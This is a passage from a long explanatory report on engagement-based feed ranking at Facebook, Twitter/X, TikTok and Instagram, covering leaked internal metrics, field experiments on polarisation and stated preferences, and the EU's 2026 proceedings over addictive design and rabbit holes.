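After the change, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall. Activity may have held steady partly because people rarely used the angry reaction. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. Larger corrections might still reduce activity.

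Other weights also caused problems. To promote live video, Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Until late 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop was worth 15 likes.

Corrections could also fail because post scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Facebook usually penalised a suspect post by halving its score, which would still leave a post that had scored a billion far above a typical one.

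### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. An article about things white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind.

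He had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own research supported part of his complaint. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, then found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. An outside analysis from 2019, which Nieman Lab (2021) summarises, found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns.

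Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted as well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

These are the parties' own explanations for their behaviour, and blaming an algorithm is convenient for them. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking change, so it is weak evidence that the change caused the rise. The change also did not consistently reward partisan publishers. In the first half of 2018, the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic, compared with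 13% for BuzzFeed and 12% for ABC News.

The complaints are plausible mainly because political parties in several countries described the same incentive, and because admitting to more negative campaigning reflects badly on them. The complaints also fit the model by Immorlica and colleagues, in which creators add whatever tricks the ranking rewards.

### Taking comments and shares out of political ranking

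Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares. The ranking formula included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a person's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank highly for someone who had no interest in it.

In tests, reducing this term for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other posts. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

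MSI had also become a test that changes had to pass before launch, so the team's repair of a fault in the metric would be rejected if it lowered MSI by much. This makes it harder in practice to do the repeated updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, because their model assumes that the designer judges each update by what people value, not by the old target.

Limiting the fix to certain topics also required Facebook to identify posts on those topics. Its classifier for political content missed too much in countries at risk of violence, so an internal plan proposed removing downstream shares from the ranking of all posts there.

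Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook went further with political posts in 2021 and stopped ranking them higher when someone was likely to comment on or share them. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the Journal that the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics.

### Facebook's reply

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She said the company had tested three versions before the launch. Backstrom said people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Facebook said in an internal memo that polarisation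 had fallen in several countries where social media use was high.

These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. But the employees who warned about the formula had mostly made a narrower claim, that it rewarded posts the company itself considered harmful, and the long-run trend in American politics is irrelevant to that claim.

The leaks also warrant some caution, because they include individual employees' opinions as well as test results. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's safety staff explains why outsiders easily misread the company's internal posts.

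According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook also maintained that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. The company had tested whether its new ranking achieved this.

### What the company's own tests found

In 2018 Facebook compared users who had the new ranking with a holdout group that kept the old one. The new ranking increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. For example, if 20% of users gave that rating under the old ranking, about 20.1% would give it under the new one. Other measures, such as whether the feed showed people who were important to the user, changed very little or not detectably.

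Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a group that had been kept off it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. If half the people were in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is less than half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. The change may still have had a smaller effect, or helped some people and hurt others, but it didn't produce the general improvement that Zuckerberg had hoped for.

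The business results were better, at least at first. In tests from August 2018, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note in which time spent looking at the feed rose over 2018. In India the change reduced daily use on Android phones. By the end of September, Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

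In the "minimal integrity holdout", the test from the first section, users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality scores were slightly more active at first but less active after two years. Removing the scores for clickbait and for pages full of ads had the largest effect. According to Merrill and Oremus, these users also saw more misinformation and more "sexual/shocking" content.

*Ranking by engagement* (2023), by a former Meta data scientist, describes a 2018 test in which Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed in place of its ranked one. After ten days, time spent was down 3% and still falling, meaningful social interactions (MSI) were down about 20%, and people saw about 15% fewer political posts.

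In a presentation that May, an employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably." *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* summarises the argument. A good ranking system hides posts from people you don't care about, so there is no downside to adding them as friends. Friend lists then fill up with acquaintances, and people become less willing to share anything personal. If so, ranking may have contributed to the decline in personal posts that Facebook wanted it to reverse. Colleagues disagreed, and a test on individual users couldn't settle the question, because the proposed harm comes from how everyone's friend lists change over years.

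### The 2020 election experiments

The best public evidence comes from a partnership between Meta, Facebook's parent company, and outside academics. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December 2020, a randomly chosen part of each sample saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm.

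According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a research question only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

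The chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and it also changed what people saw. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by about 70%, while uncivil content fell by almost half. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by about 20%, which *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists as not statistically significant. Political content increased on both platforms.

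The two groups did not differ detectably in how hostile they were to the other party, how divided they were on issues, how much they knew about the election or how likely they were to vote.

Two companion experiments on Facebook changed the feed in other ways. One removed all reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for much of the trouble. Untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of the news people saw, but polarisation didn't change, and people knew less about current events because reshares had also brought them reliable news. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users, and none of eight attitude measures changed.

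### What an unchanged attitude can show

The results are strong evidence that changing an adult American's feed for three months during an election does not noticeably change their politics. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such changes typically shift broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, or one point on the 100-point scale above.

They provide less evidence about the effects of years of ranked feeds. By 2020 most participants had used the algorithm for a long time, and anything they had learned from it might not fade in three months. In an experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative opinions, but people who switched away from it didn't move back. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions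 by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a likely reason. Users who tried the algorithm began following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards.

The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it would have missed an effect like this. But on X, hostility between parties didn't change in either direction, which matches Meta's result on that point.

The experiments also couldn't measure effects on the people who write posts. Giving a few thousand Americans a chronological feed didn't make Polish political parties more positive, and participants still saw what their friends had picked up from ranked feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same objection. If a ranking formula harms people by changing what everybody posts, it affects both groups in the experiment equally, so comparing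 them can't detect the harm.

The chronological feed also wasn't a clean test of removing engagement from the ranking, because Facebook's usual feed ranked posts by quality scores as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological feed dropped much of both. People saw less incivility but more unreliable content, and the effects of these two changes might have cancelled out. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested a narrower change. A browser extension moved posts hostile to the other party up or down in people's X feeds, and this did affect how people felt about that party.

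### The dispute over the control group

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later criticised the comparison with Facebook's ordinary feed. Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the original paper hadn't mentioned them. Using a separate Meta dataset, the critics estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views in the ordinary feed fell by about 24% after the election.

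Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced such content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the study, the gap without them would have been about 22%. This is only a rough guide because the changes covered just part of the study, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have distorted the estimate.

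The criticism therefore weakens, but does not reverse, the finding that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from unreliable content. It is less relevant to the finding about attitudes, though switching away from the normal feed might have helped more if that feed had been worse.

*Science* editor Holden Thorp published the critique with an editorial but said that the paper needed no correction, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers. Courthouse News reported that Wagner told Thorp that the company had announced changes publicly but that the research team hadn't discussed them widely. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could in principle improve its feed while researchers are studying it, but they don't claim that Meta changed its feed because of the study.

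### The feed since then

Facebook has moved away from the idea behind the 2018 change, that the feed should mainly connect people with friends and family. Meta (2023) told investors that its AI systems now chose more than 20% of the content in Facebook and Instagram feeds from accounts the user didn't follow. Zuckerberg had presented a fall in time spent as acceptable in 2018, but Meta now reported that recommendations had raised time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since the launch of its short videos. Those videos are now part of the dispute over teenagers' compulsive use.

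News also became less visible on Facebook, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes the decline to the platform's ranking. In January 2025, Meta partly reversed its 2021 decision, announcing that it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts and rank them partly by signals such as likes and views.

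Facebook still ranks by predicted engagement, alongside quality scores, surveys about individual posts and predictions of what people will dislike. Outsiders can't repeat the two-post calculation with today's weights because the only publicly known weights come from the leaks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms keep holdout groups for at least 12 months and publish the combined results. Under that rule, the public could have learned about the well-being survey and the two-year quality test without a whistleblower.

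## Twitter: what the engagement feed showed and what users said they wanted

Facebook's surveys mostly covered people's well-being or politics in general, and a change in ranking may be too weak to affect these. In February 2023 a team led by the computer scientist Smitha Milli asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see each of the tweets at the top of their feeds. The team's paper, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, directly compares an engagement target with stated preferences. Twitter became X that July and has since replaced its ranking system, so the results describe an older feed.

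### How the audit worked

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that temporarily hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of lists.

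Participants then rated the tweets from both lists, mixed in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the writer seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

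Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets however the feed is ordered. The audit collected both lists from each person, so it could separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom that person followed.

### What the ranking added

Participants detected at least slight anger in 26% of the tweets in the engagement feed and 18% of those in the chronological list. Among political tweets, the figures were 62% and 52%. Hostility to the opposing side appeared in 44% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 37% of those in the chronological list.

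Across all tweets, anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the engagement feed, and hostility was 0.24 higher. The feed's tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. These standard deviations measure how much users' average scores differ. Averages vary less than scores for single tweets, so the effects may sound larger than they are. On a scale where 1 means slightly angry and 4 means extremely angry, anger rose from about 0.35 to 0.55.

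The researchers had expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, since companies test their feeds for retention. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Readers may have misjudged some writers' moods, but the researchers got similar results for anger and hostility when they had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead.

The answers about what people wanted differed between political tweets and the rest.

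| Tweets | Answer | Newest tweets | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All | Unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political | Wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political | Unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Users liked the engagement feed slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The two lists contained similar numbers of political tweets, so users must have liked the engagement feed's other tweets slightly more. A plausible reason is that people often reply to political tweets because they object to them, while replies to jokes or sports clips are more often friendly.

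Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds, about 8% of all places, compared with 151 times in the chronological lists. No other account gained nearly as much. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, comparing the two lists didn't measure the effect of engagement ranking alone.

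The chronological list is also biased towards accounts that post often. The news agency Reuters appeared there 532 times but only 14 times in the engagement feeds. Some of the extra anger may therefore come from replacing news headlines with individual commentators.

The sample also leaned left, with left-leaning users making up 77% of participants. For them, the engagement feed doubled the share of political tweets that leaned right, from 8% to 16%. They may have rejected some of these tweets because they disagreed with the politics, regardless of the tone.

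### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. In a second version, tweets hostile to the opposing side lost half a point. A hostile tweet that the user wanted still scored 0.5, ahead of any tweet that left the user indifferent, so the penalty only affected the order of tweets that the user had rated equally.

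The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement feed | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
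| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The last row shows little, because the researchers built both new feeds from those answers. The falls in anger and hostility are more informative, since the first version didn't select for either.

Ranking by stated preference made the political mix more one-sided. The resulting feed had the largest share of tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from the other. Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement feed. Readers also didn't feel significantly better about their political opponents than they did with the engagement feed.

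In this small test, adding a second objective, the hostility penalty, corrected a fault in the first. The penalty cut attacks on the other side to 17% of political tweets without making the feed more one-sided. The feed scored just as well on users' stated preferences because they had said "yes" to nearly two-thirds of all tweets, so the penalty could choose among many tweets that were tied.

A real platform would find this harder because it has users' answers for only a tiny fraction of posts and must predict the rest. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. But a platform can choose from far more than twenty tweets, and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

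### Whether the answers can be trusted

People may misreport what they want, and someone who enjoys political fights might answer "no" out of shame. But shame doesn't seem to explain these results, because it should also have led participants to turn down attacks on their opponents. They mostly kept those and rejected attacks on their own side.

The order of the questions is a more serious concern. For each partisan tweet, participants answered the question about hostility just before saying whether they wanted to see more like it. This may have led them to reject hostile tweets more often, which would count against the engagement feed because it contained more of them. Tiredness is less of a problem for the comparison because the tweets from both lists were mixed together.

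The question itself was also vague. A "no" to "tweets like this" could refer to the topic, the author or the tone.

The audit didn't record whether participants liked or replied to the tweets they rejected, and nobody used the stated-preference feed. Their answers are therefore good evidence that the engagement feed chose political tweets poorly in users' own judgment, but weaker evidence that users would be better off with the stated-preference feed. A better test would give people that feed for several months, then check whether they kept coming back and were glad of the time they spent.

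### The users Twitter kept on a chronological feed

Twitter began ranking tweets by predicted engagement in 2016 and kept a holdout group on a chronological feed for years. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) analysed a month of data from November 2021 on marginally abusive tweets, which contain things like insults or targeted cursing but don't break Twitter's rules. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the holdout group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, but the share that was marginally abusive was about 8% higher.

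On these figures, if someone with the ranked feed sees 1,000 tweets, ten of them marginally abusive, a similar person in the holdout group would see 620, with 6.7 of them marginally abusive. The ranked feed has a lower rate of marginally abusive tweets, but its users see about 50% more of them in total because they read more.

The lower rate seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that the ranked feed was more hostile. One explanation is that Twitter's ranking didn't rely on engagement alone. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) describes a model that scored each English tweet for marginal abuse. Twitter didn't recommend tweets above a certain score to people who didn't follow the author. The tweets that ranking added from strangers had therefore passed a filter, while a chronological feed showed whatever was posted by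 the accounts a person followed.

The two studies also measured different things. A filter for abuse may miss a tweet that accuses the other party of ruining the country without cursing at anyone. The studies took place more than a year apart, with Musk's takeover in between.

Someone with the ranked feed saw about 60% more tweets than someone in the holdout group, but in the later audit, ranking raised the share of wanted tweets by only two percentage points. If people valued the extra tweets as much as the others, ranking benefited them a lot. But they may have kept reading after their real interest had ended, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model. We can't tell which happened from the number of tweets they saw.

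### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run their seven-week experiment without X's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed. About 85% said they mostly or always did.

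Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed. It was the default, so this is weak evidence that they preferred it. Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed shows the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the other 3,800, who started on the algorithmic feed, shows the effect of turning it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

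| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the shifts in opinion are small by conventional standards but appeared after just seven weeks, whereas people use such feeds for years. The experiment can't show whether the effect would keep growing.

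People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react to an algorithm differently from those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but couldn't rule out differences in personality. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average. They came from news outlets less often (11% of posts, compared with 27%) and from political activists more often (27%, compared with 22%). The share of conservative posts rose from 15% to 17%. The researchers can't say how much of that rise comes from optimising engagement, and note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The engagement target doesn't measure changes of opinion on Ukraine or Trump. Such a change doesn't mean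 that a user is worse off, and people will disagree about whether it is a harm.

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility between parties, although Milli and colleagues had found that readers felt worse about the other side after reading tweets from the engagement feed. Milli's team measured the immediate reaction to each tweet, which may fade, while Gauthier's team measured a general attitude weeks later. Ranking can affect that attitude slightly. In a trial reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension that altered people's feeds reduced hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations.

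### What X has published

In the formula that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted the same as 27 reposts, and a reply that the tweet's author then answered counted the same as 75, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In the August 2026 weights, a reply counts the same as five reposts. The lower ratio doesn't prove that replies now have less influence, because X has also replaced the model that predicts them.

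X published the code for the new model in January 2026. PPC Land reported that the model adapts the design of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, and that Musk promised updates every four weeks. According to Social Media Today, the model predicts a user's interests from the last 128 posts they engaged with. The ranking formula has the same form as in 2023, according to notes X released in May.

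The working weights followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026) found in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. The code also gives new authors a bonus and is designed to keep the feed from becoming monotonous, so it has some objectives other than engagement.

Outsiders still can't confirm that the feed people see runs on the published code. Musk promised in July to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Even if they confirmed it, the effects on users would remain unknown. The Knight First Amendment Institute said of the 2023 release that only Twitter could know the effects of choices in the code, and only if it had run A/B tests.

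Among the published weights, the large penalties for tapping "not interested" and for reporting a post come closest to reflecting stated preferences. Neither penalty applies when a user only scrolls past a post, even if that user would have answered "no" to Milli and colleagues' question about it.

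## TikTok and Instagram: compulsive use before regulators and courts

TikTok and Instagram's Reels fill the screen with one short video at a time and never run out. On TikTok, the moment someone swipes away from a video is one of the most useful signals for choosing what to show next. The main complaint about TikTok and Reels is that people, many of them teenagers, keep watching longer than they want to. In 2026 the European Commission and a Los Angeles jury considered whether the design of such apps leads to compulsive use.

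### Learning from seconds watched

A visitor to YouTube's home page chooses from a set of thumbnails, so the system mostly learns what the visitor didn't click on. A short-video feed starts a video straight away and records how the viewer reacts. An hour of videos watched for an average of 20 seconds each gives the system 180 reactions, each measured in seconds instead of as a yes or no. A swipe after one second suggests the video was a bad choice, watching to the end suggests interest, and letting it play again suggests more interest. The system can compare these reactions with other people's and adjust its choices within the same sitting.

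The system can learn a newcomer's tastes quickly from watch time, even if they follow nobody and tap nothing. But watch time doesn't show why people keep watching. They may watch a car crash out of shock, or a weight-loss video because it makes them anxious about their own body, and the system records 30 seconds either way.

The New York Times described an internal TikTok document in December 2021 that explained the ranking formula to non-technical staff in simplified form:

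score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Here P is the predicted chance of an action, E(playtime) is the predicted viewing time, and each V is the value TikTok puts on that outcome. Apart from the playtime term, this is the same kind of weighted sum that Twitter published. According to the newspaper, TikTok's ultimate goal was to add daily active users, and it pursued this through retention and time spent. The newspaper didn't report the values, so outsiders can't tell how much a second of viewing counted relative to a like.

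The document is now out of date, and TikTok may no longer have a single formula. New investors bought into the American business in January 2026. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, said in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he expected the American version's logic to become significantly different.

Meta, which owns Instagram, also had goals for time spent. At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by a double-digit percentage. Zuckerberg replied that Meta once had such goals but had since changed its approach. But dropping a company goal doesn't remove viewing time from the ranking formula. In 2023, Meta was still telling investors how much its recommendations had increased time on Instagram.

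### Scrolling, autoplay and notifications

Infinite scroll loads more videos before the user reaches the end, which removes a natural point at which to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the content has a pull of 0.9, so that each video has a 90% chance of keeping a user who no longer wants to watch. That user sits through nine unwanted videos on average. If the page ended five videos after their interest ran out, and they always stopped there, the average would be

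0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.7 unwanted videos

The benefit disappears if the user can dismiss the break with a tap and does so without thinking.

Autoplay keeps videos playing with little or no action from viewers until they choose to stop. It also makes viewing-time data less reliable, because a video that plays when nobody is watching still adds to the total.

Notifications affect how often people open the app. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open it, which protects the user from sessions that would waste their time. This protection fails if the impulsive self responds instead, as it may when a notification arrives during homework.

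None of these features needs a recommender. A company could remove them all and still rank by seconds watched, or change the ranking and keep the endless scroll. Regulators and plaintiffs usually attack the features and the ranking together, so it is hard to tell how much of any harm comes from the engagement target.

### The EU's findings on addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" they pose, including risks to users' well-being, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the DSA in February 2024. Two years later it published preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

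The Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos rewards users for scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive behaviour. It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of such behaviour, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. A team judged on retention would normally welcome more frequent opens, even though they can also be a sign of compulsive use.

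The Commission considered TikTok's existing screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommender, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

On 10 July the Commission made nearly the same case against Meta, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It objected that users can easily dismiss even the time limits Meta switches on by default for teenagers. It asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta said the findings don't accurately reflect the steps it has taken to protect teenagers, according to an excerpt in the Business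 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta found to breach EU laws with ‘addictive’ Instagram, Facebook designs* (2026).

Meta has since settled a different DSA dispute by promising to make it easier to report illegal content. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reported that the addictive-design case was still open at the start of December. The Commission is also investigating whether Facebook and Instagram lead users into "rabbit holes".

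### "Not interested" against seconds watched

The Commission announced its rabbit-hole findings against TikTok on 6 November 2026. They concern TikTok's main stream of recommendations, the "For You" feed, which shows people more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more of them they watch. Officials said that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

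The investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such clip may be harmless, but the Commission is concerned about the effect of watching hundreds in a row. A quality score that rates each video separately would not capture that effect.

According to SCL, a British association for technology law, the Commission found that TikTok's system gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit request to see less of something. The invented example below shows how this can happen. Each expected second of viewing adds 1 point to a video's score, and the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap is multiplied by −50 and added to the score.

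| Video | Expected seconds | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss diary | 25 | 10% | 20 | −5 |
| Cooking lesson | 15 | 1% | 14.5 | −0.5 |

The diary ranks first even though the user is ten times as likely to reject it. TikTok could reverse the order by making the penalty more negative than about −111, or by no longer counting viewing time. The Commission suggests the second change, along with more reliance on explicit preferences, controls that are easier to find, and regular testing.

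Its officials also said that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. A formula like this one could produce that effect. If someone has rejected weight-loss videos but lingers on the next one, the system's estimate of how long they will watch such videos rises, and the old rejection counts for less.

Without viewing time, TikTok would have to rely more on other signals, which also have faults. The Commission blames likes as well as viewing for the loops, and Facebook's experience suggests that ranking by comments would reward arguments. People who never tap anything would get recommendations based on very little information. TikTok could instead ignore viewing time only for sensitive topics, much as Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. TikTok would need a reliable way to identify those topics.

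The Commission says it analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Outsiders therefore can't check how often real users fall into these loops, or how a feed ranked without using viewing time would perform.

A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The law entitles users to a feed without personalisation, but an official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). Nearly everyone may prefer the personalised feed, but it may also be that few people know about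 the alternative, or that the alternative is dull. Someone who wants fewer videos about dieting may still want a personalised feed.

### TikTok's own account of the risk

TikTok had already acknowledged part of the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company accepted that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching such "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. It also accepted that recommenders may contribute to extended use.

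TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which uses models to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that may be harmful in bulk. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium afterwards, partly because of the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that this is the wrong evidence, since dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove. TikTok also judged its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by whether their feeds changed. A safety team that tries to raise adoption has the same problem as a product team that tries to raise engagement, because adoption can rise without anyone being safer.

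Holdout groups could provide better evidence, but they raise their own ethical problem. According to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes, TikTok withheld a change intended to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know from this whether the change would have saved him. But a company has less excuse for withholding a feature for months if it believes the feature protects people than if it is testing a new button.

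### How soon the EU could act, and on what basis

Neither TikTok nor Meta has yet had to pay a fine in these cases. Each company can examine the evidence and reply or offer changes, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped to take in as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

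In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the addictive-design cases have a weak legal basis. The DSA requires platforms to reduce systemic risks but doesn't mention infinite scroll or autoplay, and the Commission hasn't used its power to issue guidelines on addictive design. A court might decide that Meta couldn't have known what the law required. Morgan accepts that compulsive use is a serious harm but objects to how the Commission is enforcing the law.

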